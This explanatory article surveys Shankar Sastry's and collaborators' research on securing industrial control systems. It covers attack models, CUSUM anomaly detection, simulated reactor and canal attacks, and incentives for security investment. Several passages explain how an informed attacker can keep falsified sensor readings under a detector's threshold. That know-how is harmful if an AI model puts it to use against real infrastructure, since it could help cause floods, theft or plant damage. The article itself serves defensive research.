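# Shankar Sastry on the security and resilience of cyber-physical and autonomous systems

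## Keeping a physical system safe during an attack: the problem Sastry set out

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that networked computers measure and control, such as a power grid, an irrigation canal or a self-driving car. Someone who breaks into those computers can steal or corrupt data, or disrupt the physical process, for example by sending a false command that opens a valve or blocking a command that would start a pump. Secure control is the design of estimation and control methods that keep the physical process meeting its goals while an attacker interferes with its signals.

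In 2008, Shankar Sastry, a control theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues defined the problem of keeping a physical system safe during an attack. Sastry took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1981, taught at MIT and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1983, according to *S. Shankar Sastry* by CITRIS, a University of California research centre that he once directed. He also ran the Information Technology Office at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and was Berkeley's dean of engineering from 2008 to 2018. His research includes nonlinear control, robotic surgery and unmanned aircraft.

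In a control loop that regulates the water level in a tank, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, usually a small industrial computer. The controller compares the reading with the target level, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, such as a motorised valve. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor measures it again. A large plant has many such loops. Operators watch the readings and set the targets for the local controllers through a network of computers called the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. An attacker can interfere with the readings sent to a controller, the commands sent to an actuator, or any of the devices themselves.

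### TRUST and operating through attacks

Sastry's base for this work was TRUST, the Team for Research in Ubiquitous Secure Technology, a centre that the US National Science Foundation announced in April 2005 with him as director. The announcement, *UC Berkeley to lead $19 million NSF center on cybersecurity research* (2005), gave a budget of nearly $19 million for the first five years and named eight universities: Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Mills, San Jose State, Smith, Stanford and Vanderbilt. The centre continued after those five years, and Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a total of $37.3 million and an end date of October 2015.

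Control systems were only one part of TRUST's work. *TRUST Center Overview* (Sastry, 2011), a set of slides for a meeting in Washington, divided the research into financial, health and physical infrastructure. The financial work dealt with web browsers, malware and online fraud, and the health work with patient records and home monitoring. Secure control came under physical infrastructure, along with sensor networks and the privacy of household electricity data. The centre then had 168 people, including lawyers and economists as well as engineers.

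Sastry explained the purpose of the TRUST centre in a 2005 interview, CITRIS's *A matter of TRUST*. He divided the history of computer security into three generations. Researchers first tried to prevent attacks, then worked on detecting intrusions and limiting the damage. TRUST would start the third generation, "operating through attacks", which meant keeping critical infrastructure running after an attacker had got in. A small community of scientists and engineers had built the internet for users they expected to behave well, but the general public had since joined it. Sastry reasoned that nobody could rebuild it from scratch, so some attacks would succeed, and designers had to decide in advance what would happen then. He wanted systems that "degrade gracefully", losing performance gradually instead of collapsing. This is usually called resilience, the ability to keep essential functions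 going during an attack or fault and to recover afterwards.

He added that even the best research would be irrelevant if companies such as Cisco and Microsoft left it out of their products, which is partly why TRUST employed economists. In 2005, though, "operating through attacks" was still too vague to serve as a technical programme. An engineer would need to know which functions must survive, for how long, and what the attacker could do.

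### What a deliberate attacker changes

Sastry took up those questions in 2008 with Alvaro Cárdenas and Saurabh Amin, both then at Berkeley. Their position paper *Secure Control* defined the problem and examined the defences that information security and control theory could supply. A companion paper from the same year, *Research Challenges for the Security of Control Systems*, put the problem into mathematical form. The argument, model and definitions that follow are from the second paper.

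Information security already had mature tools: authentication to establish who sent a message, access control to limit who may do what, and integrity checks to reveal tampering. Cárdenas and colleagues considered these necessary but not sufficient for control systems, because the field had focused on protecting information. Its researchers had not studied how an attack affects the estimation and control algorithms and, through them, the physical world. In particular, nobody had worked out how an adversary with access to a few devices in a control network would choose what to do with them.

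Most of the protection SCADA systems had came from reliability engineering, which guards against random faults rather than deliberate ones. Suppose a radio link loses one message in ten, each independently of the rest. The chance of losing thirteen particular messages in a row is one in ten trillion, which an engineer can reasonably ignore. But a jammer can cause the same thirteen losses at will, and can wait until the process is already close to its limits. Amin's later Berkeley thesis, *On Cyber Security for Networked Control Systems*, notes that work on robust and fault-tolerant control had left out cyberattacks, while work on computer security had left out the physical system.

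People in the industry tended to give other reasons for treating control systems as a special case. Operators cannot easily patch software, because taking a plant offline may need months of planning. In March 2008 a nuclear power plant shut down by accident after an update rebooted a monitoring computer on its business network and the safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water. Controllers also have to act in real time, and old equipment has little spare capacity for encryption. Cárdenas and colleagues accepted these points but thought the connection to the physical world mattered more. They also pointed out that control networks are in one respect easier to defend than office networks. Intrusions may stand out because the layout is fixed, the traffic is regular and the protocols are few.

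The physical connection also helps the defender. Water and steam follow known physical laws, so a defender who knows how the process should respond to a command can check whether the readings make sense and, if they do not, change the commands.

Their main example was the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. The trouble began in January 2000, almost as soon as a contractor had installed the control system, and lasted four months. Pumps failed to run when needed, alarms did not reach the operators, and the control centre lost contact with pumping stations. About a million litres of sewage flooded the grounds of a hotel, a park and a river. The operators first suspected a leak in the pipes. Later they saw valves opening without their command, but still did not suspect an attack. They discovered only after months of logging that spoofed controllers were activating the valves,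 and finding the culprit took longer still. He was a disgruntled former employee of the contractor, and he hoped the water company would hire him to fix the problem. By the time he was found, he had launched 46 reported attacks.

Maroochy is good evidence that an attack through the computers can do physical harm, and that operators may spend months mistaking it for a fault. It is weaker evidence that established information security tools are inadequate, because proper authentication of the controllers might well have stopped an outsider from impersonating them. An insider is harder to stop, since someone who helped install a system may hold valid keys, and false commands sent with those keys would pass the check. Cárdenas and colleagues knew of very few confirmed attacks, thought some reports on SCADA security were overly alarmist, and noted that existing safeguards might prevent the worst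 outcomes.

### The attacks in symbols

To reason about attackers in general, Cárdenas and colleagues started from the standard linear model of a physical process:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here k counts time steps. The state x(k) is a list of numbers that describes the process at step k, such as the levels in a row of connected tanks. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, including the effect of one tank on the next. The commands are u(k), and B translates them into changes in the state. The noise w(k) represents disturbances and model errors, which the three researchers treated as random, with a Gaussian distribution and an average of zero. The sensor readings are y(k), and C determines which parts of the state the sensors pick up, since operators often cannot measure everything they would like to know.

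An attack adds one term to each equation:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k) + Γr(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + Ψz(k)

Γ and Ψ fix where the attacker's interference enters, and r(k) and z(k) are the interference itself. Cárdenas and colleagues set Γ = B for attacks on commands and Ψ = C for attacks on readings. From the step at which the attack begins, the two main kinds of attack then look like this:

| Target | Denial-of-service attack | Deception attack |
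|---|---|---|
| Command i | r_i(k) = −u_i(k): the true command cancels out and the actuator receives zero | r_i(k) = −u_i(k) + α_i(k): the actuator receives the attacker's value α_i(k) |
| Reading of state i | z_i(k) = −x_i(k): the true value disappears from the readings | z_i(k) = −x_i(k) + β_i(k): the attacker's value β_i(k) takes its place |

A denial-of-service attack stops readings or commands from arriving. An attacker can do this by jamming a radio channel, flooding the network with traffic or disabling a device. A deception attack replaces true signals with false ones, which requires a secret key or control of a sensor or controller. A correct measurement labelled with the wrong time or sender also counts as false.

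Mathematically, denial of service is a deception attack whose false value is zero. In practice, though, plant operators can tell something is wrong when a channel goes silent, while a plausible false reading goes unnoticed unless someone checks it against the physics of the plant. Blocked signals are therefore the simpler case, and Cárdenas and colleagues based their first definition of security on them.

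### A definition of security

Control engineers normally judge a controller by its performance, such as how closely it tracks a target or how little energy it uses. Cárdenas and colleagues argued that during an attack, the main objective should be the safety of the physical process. They expressed this objective as keeping the system within a safe set, the range of states it must never leave. For example, each water level might have to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

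The attacker in their definition is a (p,q)-adversary, who picks p channels and blocks all of them for q units of time. The channels may carry readings to the controller or commands to the actuators. Given a safe set P and a small number ε, a system is (p,q,ε) secure if for every (p,q)-adversary there is a control sequence for which

Pr[x(k) ∈ P] ≥ 1 − ε for every step k from 0 to N.

In words, whichever p channels the attacker blocks for q steps, some sequence of commands keeps the state inside the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. Each command may depend only on the information the controller has at that moment.

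A made-up system without noise illustrates the definition. Its state is a single number that starts at 1 and follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and its safe set runs from −10 to 10. If an attacker blocks all commands from the start, u(k) = 0 and the state grows by a fifth at every step, reaching 8.9 after 12 steps and 10.7 after 13. With one blocked channel and no randomness, the system is therefore (1,12,0) secure, provided that the next command is strong enough to pull the state back, but not (1,13,0) secure.

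Both the process and the timing affect that number. If the factor were 0.8 instead of 1.2, the state would shrink on its own and an attacker could block commands forever without doing harm. With the factor at 1.2, if the state were at 5 when the blocking began, four blocked steps would push it past 10, so an attacker who can watch the process will wait for such a moment.

The definition is less strict than it looks. The probability applies to each step separately, not to the whole run. If ε is 1 per cent and excursions at different steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has about a 63 per cent chance of leaving the safe set at least once. The wording "for every adversary there is a control sequence" also allows a different sequence for each attack, but a real operator has to choose a control rule before knowing which attack will come. A stricter definition would require one rule that works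 against all attacks.

Cárdenas and colleagues left open how to tell whether a given system is secure in this sense and how to find the commands that keep it safe.

### Calculating the commands

The same three researchers gave a partial answer in a 2009 paper. They again considered a linear, discrete-time system whose readings and commands travel over a network. For a class of denial-of-service attacks, they showed how to compute a feedback controller that minimises a chosen objective function while respecting limits on the state (safety) and on the strength of the commands (power). The controller is causal, meaning it uses only data that have already arrived. Sastry's later slides on CPS-VO, *Towards a Theory of Resilient CPS Systems*, list the paper beside his group's canal and chemical-reactor experiments.

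The calculation is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective in which certain matrices of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only better than those near it. Standard software handles them well at moderate size, which gave engineers a practical way to apply the definition.

Suppose the power limit in the example above means that no command can exceed 1 in size. The strongest possible correction then turns a state x into 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. After eight blocked steps the state is 4.3, and the controller can bring it back. After nine it is 5.16, and even with the strongest correction at every later step, it keeps growing and leaves the safe set at step 28. The power limit therefore cuts the longest tolerable attack from 12 steps to 8.

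Any calculation that stops at a fixed step can miss a failure that comes later. In the same example, the system that is bound to leave its limits is still at 6.2 at step 20, well inside them, so a check that stopped there would pass it.

### Dropping the horizon and the jamming budget

Claudio De Persis and Pietro Tesi, control theorists at the University of Groningen, objected to this part of the set-up. The 2009 paper, in the description by De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, assumes a maximum number of jamming actions over a prescribed, finite period. Their own analysis has no final step and no such budget. It also makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy, which may change while the attack is under way. They do need some limit, because an unstable process cannot survive if the jammer never stops. Their limit is on the total jammed time up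 to any time t:

total jammed time ≤ κ + t/τ

The constant κ is a fixed allowance that covers, for example, an attack at start-up. In the long run, the jammer may be active for at most a fraction 1/τ of the time. While the channel is jammed, the actuator keeps applying the last command it received.

De Persis and Tesi's proof treats the system as alternating between two modes. The state shrinks at some rate λ while communication works, and may grow at a rate of at most ρ during jamming. The system is stable if the shrinking outweighs the growth on average. Ignoring a correction for the time between controller updates, this means that jamming must take up less than λ/(λ + ρ) of the time, which is one half when the two rates are equal. De Persis and Tesi showed that a more aggressive controller can raise this limit to any level short of 100 per cent, but it requires more frequent updates and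 may cause larger overshoots.

Limiting the total jamming time is not enough when the controller can transmit only at separate moments, because a jammer can block every transmission with very short pulses that add up to almost no time. *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2015) therefore limits how often jamming may start as well as how long it may last, and extends the proof to processes with outside disturbances. In one of its remedies, the system tries to transmit more often as soon as a transmission fails, so that control resumes soon after the jamming stops.

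The guaranteed tolerance can be very low. In a numerical example with an unstable process of two variables, the theory guaranteed stability only with jamming for about 3 per cent of the time. In a simulation, the same process stayed stable with jamming for about 42 per cent of the time. De Persis and Tesi took this as a sign that their bound is conservative, and it surely is. But the simulated jamming was random, and an attacker who studied the process might choose a much more damaging pattern. The true limit against such an attacker could be anywhere between the two figures, or above them.

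The two approaches also guarantee different things. De Persis and Tesi prove stability, which means that the state dies away over time or stays within a bound that depends on the disturbances. They do not prove that it stays inside a given safe set along the way, and the overshoot they permit grows with the allowance κ. In the example above, an attacker could use the whole allowance at the start by blocking thirteen steps in a row. With strong enough commands afterwards, the state would peak at 10.7 and then return to zero. If the state were the level in a tank 10 metres high, the tank would overflow, and the system would fail under the definition of Cárdenas, Amin and Sastry even though it met the standard of De Persis and Tesi.

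## Detecting false sensor data and responding to it

The 2008 definition of security covered only blocked signals, but false readings can make a controller correct a problem that does not exist. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), by Cárdenas, Amin, Sastry and three others, proposed a way to detect false readings and keep the process safe once they appear.

Cárdenas and colleagues were motivated mainly by Stuxnet, a computer worm that a Belarusian security company discovered in Iran in June 2010. Stuxnet reprogrammed the industrial controllers of one kind of plant. It exploited four previously unknown software flaws, used stolen certificates to make its files look genuine, and concealed its changes from anyone inspecting the controllers. Antivirus software would not have stopped it. Cárdenas and colleagues argued that even attackers who can hide their code cannot hide the physical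 effect they want. To cause that effect, they must send readings or commands that do not fit the plant's normal behavior, and a defender can look for these anomalies without knowing how the attackers got in.

### How the detector works

The detector needs a model of the plant, for which the six researchers used linear equations like those of the 2008 papers. At each time step, the model takes the commands that the controller has sent and predicts what each sensor should read. The detector then takes the size of the gap between the predicted reading ŷ(k) and the received reading ỹ(k), and subtracts a small allowance b. It adds the result to a running total S, which starts at zero and never falls below it:

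S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |ỹ(k) − ŷ(k)| − b)

If S(k) exceeds a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm. Engineers call this method CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

The allowance is slightly larger than the average gap in normal operation, so the total falls back towards zero when the gaps come only from ordinary model errors and rises when a larger gap persists. With an allowance of 4.1, for example, a gap of 24.1 adds 20 to the total at each step, and the total reaches a threshold of 10,000 in 500 steps. A detector that judged each reading separately might never react to a gap of that size.

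The standard form of CUSUM requires the statistical distribution of the readings during an attack, which nobody can know in advance because an attacker can send anything. Cárdenas and colleagues used a version that assumes only that the gap averages less than b in normal operation and more than b during an attack.

Once an alarm sounds, the system stops using the suspect sensor and feeds the controller the predicted reading instead. This is meant to keep the process safe until a person can investigate, but a false alarm makes the controller ignore a working sensor. Raising the threshold τ makes false alarms exponentially rarer, but the time needed to detect an attack grows in proportion to τ.

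### The simulated reactor

Cárdenas and colleagues tested the method on a simplified simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that control engineers use as a standard test problem. Two gases react in a vessel of 122 cubic metres to form a liquid product. The vessel normally runs at 2,700 kPa and could be damaged or explode above the safety limit of 3,000 kPa. Releasing gas lowers the pressure but wastes raw material, so operators save money by running close to the limit.

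Without a detector, falsifying the pressure sensor alone could push the plant past its 3,000 kPa limit. When the sensor reported its lowest possible value, the controller closed the release valve to build up pressure, and the true pressure passed the limit after about 20 hours. The same kind of attack on the production-rate or gas-mixture sensor did not make the plant unsafe, and neither did denial of service. In 20 runs with the pressure readings blocked for 20 hours, the controller kept using the last value it had received, and the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. An operator who can protect only one sensor should therefore choose the pressure sensor.

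To set the allowances, the researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times without attacks and measured the average gap for each sensor. This gave b = 4.1 kPa for pressure. Because the reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe, they could accept slow detection in return for few false alarms, and set τ at 10,000 for the pressure sensor.

They then halved the pressure readings. Without the detector, the true pressure passed the limit at hour 23.2. With it, the alarm came at hour 10.7 and the predicted readings kept the reactor safe. The detector raised no false alarms in 1,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each, or about four and a half years of simulated operation, although a real plant would have disturbances that the simulation lacks.

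The first 1,000 runs produced no false alarms, so the researchers cut all the thresholds to a tenth and repeated the runs to see what a false alarm would do. This time there were 220 false alarms. The highest pressure after one was 2,779 kPa according to the paper's text and 2,794 kPa according to its table, compared with 2,757 kPa in the runs without alarms. Both figures are more than 200 kPa below the limit.

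### How much an attacker can hide

A well-informed attacker can keep the total just below the threshold. Cárdenas and colleagues assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows the model, the commands, the allowance and the threshold. If the attacker shifts a reading by a constant amount c for n steps, the total grows to n(c − b). It stays within τ only if

c ≤ τ/n + b

For the pressure sensor, this allows a bias of 104.1 kPa if the attack has to stay hidden for 100 steps, but only 14.1 kPa if it has to stay hidden for 1,000 steps.

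Whether such a bias is dangerous depends on how fast the plant reacts. A controller that holds the reported pressure at 2,700 kPa will let the true pressure rise by roughly the amount of the bias, so an attacker would need a bias of about 300 kPa to reach the limit. By the formula, a bias of that size can stay hidden for only 33 steps. We can estimate the length of a step from the halved readings, which were about 1,350 kPa too low and would have pushed the total past 10,000 at the eighth step. If that attack began at hour 10, as others in the study did, a step lasted about six minutes. The bias could then stay hidden for a little over three hours, but the reactor needs at least ten hours to reach the limit.

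The simulation results are consistent with this estimate. The researchers also tried stealthy attacks that did as much damage as possible at the start, and others that began gently and grew. Attacks lasting 20 hours escaped detection but left the plant safe at the chosen thresholds, even when the attacker controlled all three sensors. The sudden attacks had little effect because the reactor had barely begun to respond when the total reached the threshold, and after that only tiny falsifications could go undetected.

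Much of this safety comes from the choice of threshold. With τ at 60,000, an attacker could hide a bias of 304 kPa for 20 hours, which is more than the whole margin. A bias no larger than b also stays hidden however long the attack lasts. In the reactor, b is a harmless 4.1 kPa, but a small error can be worth a lot to someone stealing a little at a time.

### Stealing water from the Gignac canal

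Sastry's group had already carried out a theft of this kind on the Gignac irrigation canal in southern France. The canal is a chain of pools separated by automatic gates. Sensors measure the water level in each pool, and controllers move the gates to hold it steady while farmers draw water through side outlets. The canal's manager was familiar with the threat. According to Sastry's slides on CPS-VO, people had already interfered with sensors to steal water, tampered with controllers and stolen solar panels.

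The test took place on 12 October 2009. In *Stealthy deception attacks on water SCADA systems*, Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2010) reported that false signals let them take water from the canal without anyone noticing until the attack ended. They had designed the attack using a model of how water flows between the pools and tried it in simulation first. Amin's thesis, *On Cyber Security for Networked Control Systems*, adds that the experiment revealed new weaknesses in the SCADA system then in use.

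The canal and reactor results are consistent. The reactor attacker had to raise the pressure by 300 kPa, whereas a water thief gains something at every step without having to push the system to its limits. Keeping a process inside its safe set can prevent an explosion or a flood but still allow theft.

The test shows what a very well-informed attacker can do, but it is weaker evidence of how likely such an attack is. In *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems—Part I*, Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2013) assumed that the attacker knows how the canal behaves, how the operators' diagnostic scheme is set up and what the sensors and controllers are sending. An employee or contractor might know all this, but a passing thief would not.

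In *Cyber Security of Water SCADA Systems—Part II*, Amin, Litrico and colleagues (2013) designed a set of estimators that run in parallel. Each one is unaffected by a single type of fault or attack but responds to all the others, so the pattern of responses indicates what has gone wrong and where. The researchers found that a more accurate model of the water flow improved detection.

The slides on CPS-VO list the practical lessons that the group passed on to the European Commission and to Cemagref, the French research institute that worked with them. Sensors close to the outlets matter most for detection. An attack on the sensors in one place does not degrade the whole canal, but a coordinated attack on sensors in several pools can escape detection. This makes physical sense because a loss of water in one pool soon affects its neighbours, and a thief who controls only one sensor cannot hide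 those effects.

### Plants that leave less time

Cárdenas and colleagues acknowledged that the reactor was an easy case. It changes slowly and follows the linear model closely, and its control system was well designed to withstand faults. They estimated that a human operator could take a couple of hours to respond, and warned that many large plants are less resilient.

Two years later, Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013) showed how much depended on the simplified simulation. In *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, they used the full Tennessee Eastman model, which has 41 measurements and is much less linear. Even when the false values stayed within the range seen during an ordinary disturbance, some attacks on single sensors shut the plant down, after anywhere from about 20 minutes to more than 8 hours. A false pressure reading took 8 hours, but a false temperature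 reading took only about 20 minutes, because the speed of the reaction rises exponentially with temperature. A detector that takes an hour or two would be far too late for the fastest of these attacks, and so would most human operators.

Denial of service was also more dangerous than it had seemed. In the full model, the effects of blocking the pressure sensor for ten hours ranged from negligible to a complete shutdown, depending on when the blocking began. The controller had little to correct if the last reading it received was close to the target, but if that reading was low, the controller kept raising the pressure until the blocking ended.

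Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014), in *CPS*, studied this timing problem for many of the plant's sensors. With the worst timing, the plant stayed safe for between less than an hour and more than 20 hours, depending on the sensor. An attacker could not count on the worst case, because they would have to choose a moment without knowing whether a better one would come. The plant was also harder to disrupt when it was running steadily. Still, the 2011 conclusion that denial of service has a negligible effect holds only for the simplified reactor, and even for that reactor, 20 runs were too few to rule out harm from a badly timed blockage.

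The response to an alarm has a similar weakness. A controller that works from predictions alone gets no correction from the sensor, so errors in the model can build up. They remained small in the reactor, but in an unstable process like the earlier example with a factor of 1.2, a prediction error would grow more than tenfold in 13 steps. The controller of such a process can rely on predictions only very briefly, and a false alarm could itself cause an accident.

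### Judging detectors by the damage they allow

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues criticised how researchers usually tested such detectors, which was to launch a fixed set of attacks and count how many the detector caught. An attacker who knows the threshold will stay below it, so the detection rate against that attacker is zero by definition. Urbina and colleagues proposed measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the process in a given time, and comparing this with the average time between false alarms.

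CUSUM did well by that measure. Most earlier studies used detectors that judge each reading separately, which lets an attacker falsify every reading by almost the full threshold. Once CUSUM's running total is close to τ, the attacker can falsify each reading by only about the allowance b. Urbina and colleagues tried to make a tank overflow without setting off an alarm in a small water-treatment plant built for research. Detectors that judged readings separately could prevent this only with thresholds so low that they caused very many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

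The researchers considered that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. Operators might soon start to ignore them, and an automatic response would keep switching off a healthy sensor. The reactor had no false alarms in 40,000 simulated hours, which suggests that the problem is much harder with real equipment and less time to spare.

Tests on another part of the same plant showed the limits of linear models. This part controls the acidity of the water by adding acid, and a pH below 5 can damage the filters and pipes. A simple linear model combined with CUSUM caught every attack in the first round of tests. But attackers who adapted to the detector could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, even against a more elaborate linear model. The best nonlinear model delayed this to just over five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. An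 operator could not investigate an alarm in that time, and an attack that evades the detector would not raise one.

A controller's design can help against some attacks. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues let a hidden attacker interfere with an actuator. A controller that responded to accumulated error as well as current error brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, while one that responded only to current error left it too high. Responding to accumulated error did not help against false sensor readings, because the accumulated error was then false as well.

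### When no reading can be trusted

All these detectors need some true information. Urbina and colleagues point out that if an attacker controls every sensor and actuator, the readings can match the predictions exactly while the real process moves into an unsafe state. Stuxnet came close to this. According to *A systems and control perspective of CPS security* (Dibaji, Pirani and colleagues, 2019), it recorded normal readings at a uranium enrichment plant and replayed them to the monitoring systems while it damaged the centrifuges. A detector that received only the replayed readings and the usual commands would have found nothing wrong. The claim that attackers cannot hide their physical effect therefore holds only while some accurate measurement of that effect reaches the defender.

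One remedy is to collect the same data at two points. Krotofil and Cárdenas built a small test system in which a compromised controller showed the operators old readings. Their monitor compared the data going into the controller with the data on the operators' screen, and raised an alarm when the two differed. This method can't detect corrupted sensors, because both copies would then contain the same false data.

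A system could also warn operators before there is any proof of an attack. *Grounds for Suspicion* proposes a measure that rises when a stealthy attack would be feasible or when the process moves close to an unsafe region, and reports early warnings in simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process. Operators could then start saving evidence. But a plant that runs near its limits to save money might set off these warnings all the time.

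More recent work tries to recover the true readings so that a plant doesn't have to run on predictions. Tabatabaei, Gallo and Al-Dabbagh (2025), in *Secure state and output estimation for accommodation of false data injection attacks*, consider a large system of connected parts, each with its own controller, in which an attacker alters the readings that the parts send one another. If an attack leaves a visible discrepancy, their method uses it to calculate and remove what the attacker added.

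Stealthy attacks produce no discrepancy to use, so Tabatabaei and colleagues use the physical connections between the parts instead. If water flows from one tank into another, for instance, the level in the lower tank carries information about the upper one that does not pass through the network. Depending on how the parts are connected, this method recovers some or all of the true state, which the local controller can use in place of the false readings. The method requires uncompromised local sensors and an accurate linear model of the neighbouring parts, and the three researchers have shown it working only in simulation.

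## Why operators protect shared systems too little

When an operator on a shared network pays for a detector to protect its plant, part of the benefit goes to other operators. An attacker who takes over one company's poorly protected computers can use them to flood the network with traffic, so other operators lose messages too. In this situation, called interdependent security, one operator's risk depends on whether others protect themselves. Sastry studied the problem with Amin and Galina Schwartz, another Berkeley researcher, and they concluded that operators tend to spend too little on security.

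In *Managing risks in large scale interdependent CPS*, a talk based on joint work with Sastry and Aron Laszka, Schwartz (2016) used hacked road signs to explain when a risk is shared. In May 2016, pranksters changed the messages on electronic signs beside a Dallas highway. The signs had no remote access, so the pranksters had to break the password and type at the control panel. An attack on one sign could not spread to the next. Signs from another manufacturer did allow remote access. According to a government alert that Schwartz cited, they all had the same default password, so their owners shared a risk whether they knew it or not.

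### The two-stage game

Amin, Schwartz and Sastry modeled the problem as a game between operators in *Security Interdependencies for Networked Control Systems with Identical Agents* (2010) and developed the model further in *Security of interdependent and identical networked control systems* (2013). Each operator first decides whether to pay for security. It then runs its plant over the shared network, choosing commands to minimize a combined average of the plant's deviations from its target and the effort spent correcting them.

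The plant follows the linear model from the 2008 papers, except that messages can now get lost:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + ν(k)Bu(k) + w(k)

y(k) = γ(k)Cx(k) + v(k)

Here v(k) is sensor noise. The factor ν(k) is 1 if the command arrives and 0 if it does not, and γ(k) does the same for the reading. The probability of a loss depends on what all the operators decided in the first stage:

Unsecured operator: p + (1 − p)β(n)

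Secured operator: β(n)

In these formulas, p is the operator's own failure risk and β(n) is the shared risk, which rises with the number n of unsecured operators. If p is 10 per cent and the shared risk is 5 per cent, an unsecured operator loses 14.5 per cent of its messages and a secured one loses 5 per cent. Paying for security therefore removes an operator's own risk but leaves it exposed to the shared risk.

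Sastry's slides on CPS-VO combine the two lines into one formula, with an indicator labeled 1 for a secured operator. The label must be a mistake, because it would mean that paying for security raises the risk. The slides' cost formula adds the cost of security when the indicator is 0, and Schwartz's talk gives the two lines as written above.

An operator's gain from security depends on what the other operators do. Incentives are increasing if an operator gains more from securing its system once another has done so, and decreasing if it gains less. In both cases, Amin and colleagues compared the Nash equilibria, where no operator can lower its own cost by changing its decision alone, with the outcome that has the lowest total cost. Over a wide range of security costs, the operators secured less than was best for the group because each ignored the benefit to the others. The researchers concluded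 that regulation to encourage security investment is desirable.

### An illustration with two operators

Suppose that two operators share a network and that security costs each of them 9. These numbers are made up. Running costs are 10 each if both secure and 22 each if neither does. If only one secures, its running cost is 14 and the other's is 16. One operator's total cost is then:

| Its own decision | The other secures | The other does not |
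|---|---|---|
| Secures | 10 + 9 = 19 | 14 + 9 = 23 |
| Does not secure | 16 | 22 |

Each operator is better off not securing its plant, whatever the other does. Together they pay 44, although securing both plants would cost only 38.

Security lowers an operator's running cost by 8 if the other operator is unsecured (from 22 to 14) but by only 6 if the other is secured (from 16 to 10), so each has less incentive to buy security once the other has it. A subsidy of 2 cuts the price of security from 9 to 7, and only one operator buys it. The two operators' total cost, including the subsidized part of the price, then falls from 44 to 39. With a subsidy above 3, both operators buy security and the total falls to 38. Most of the saving comes from securing the first operator, so a regulator with little money might reasonably stop at the smaller subsidy.

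With these running costs, the operators buy too little security at any price between 6 and 14, not just at 9. Below 6, both buy it without help, and above 14, it isn't worth buying for either plant.

Increasing incentives call for a different policy. In a modified version of the example, security costs 6, and running costs with one secured plant are 17 for the secured operator and 18 for the other. Securing now saves an operator 5 in running costs if the other is unsecured and 8 if the other is secured. Neither operator would therefore secure first, but both would stay secured once they had done so. A subsidy just above 1 would persuade one operator to secure, the other would follow, and the regulator could then withdraw the subsidy.

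Whether an operator's incentive to protect itself rises or falls as its neighbours add security depends on the plant. In Schwartz's version, which counts only the chance of a breach, the incentive always rises, because an operator that may suffer a breach anyway gains less from protecting itself. With a shared risk of 50 per cent, it gains half as much as an operator with no shared risk. In a control system, running costs can climb faster and faster as more messages go missing, especially if the process is unstable. Security is then most valuable when the neighbours have none, which probably explains why the incentive can also fall as they add it.

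### Who should pay, and how much

A regulator could also require both operators to buy security. In the original example, each would pay 19 instead of 22, without a subsidy. This works well because the operators are identical. If security cost one of them 12, requiring both to buy it would bring their total cost to 41, compared with 39 if only the other operator bought it.

The theory also applies when operators differ. Schwartz studied a large population of operators with different security costs and found that they invest only if their cost is below a cut-off, which is always lower than the cut-off that is best for everyone. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, studied large networks in which some members have many more connections than others, and showed how to change each member's private costs so that selfish decisions minimise the total cost.

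According to the survey *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022), Naghizadeh and Liu proved that no scheme can guarantee the best level of security, pay for itself and leave everyone free to stay out. Suppose the two operators finance the subsidy with a levy on themselves, so that each pays 19 in all. An operator that leaves the scheme while the other stays secured pays only 16, so it has a reason to leave. The survey describes a scheme that meets all three conditions for cellular networks, where those who do not pay can be excluded, but a power company can hardly stop its neighbours from benefiting when it secures its own computers.

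The regulator also has to know how much to offer. If it offered 2 when the operators needed more than 3, it would get one secured plant instead of two. Schwartz acknowledged that data on these risks are scarce and that assessments rest mostly on expert opinion.

People also don't always respond to risks as the game assumes. In *BASCPS* (2020), 145 students at Purdue University divided 24 units of defence among the links of a network over ten rounds, and learned after each round whether an attack had succeeded. On average, they put more units on the critical link over time, but their tendency to spread defences across the network barely weakened. Professional operators may do better than students, but they rarely get ten quick rounds of feedback. If they misjudge where protection matters, a subsidy could increase spending without improving security much.

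### Attacks that look like faults

The game's formula multiplies the operator's own risk by the shared risk, which is correct only if the two are independent. In *Integration of Resilient Control and Economic Incentives*, Amin (2013) calls the operator's own failures in this model faults and the shared ones attacks. Sastry states in his slides that faults and attacks are not independent. Their dependence makes little difference when both risks are small. If the risks are 10 and 5 per cent, the combined risk is between 10 and 15 per cent however the two are related.

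A more practical difficulty, according to the slides, is that attacks and faults are hard or costly to tell apart. The operators at Maroochy took months to do it. A regulator who cannot establish whether a failure began with an attack, or in whose computers it began, will struggle to fine the responsible company. *In quest of benchmarking security risks to cyber physical systems* (Amin, Schwartz and Hussain, 2013) argues for this reason that a sound risk assessment must cover institutions as well as technical defences. A subsidy for installing protection does not require anyone to assign blame, but somebody still has to check that the protection works.

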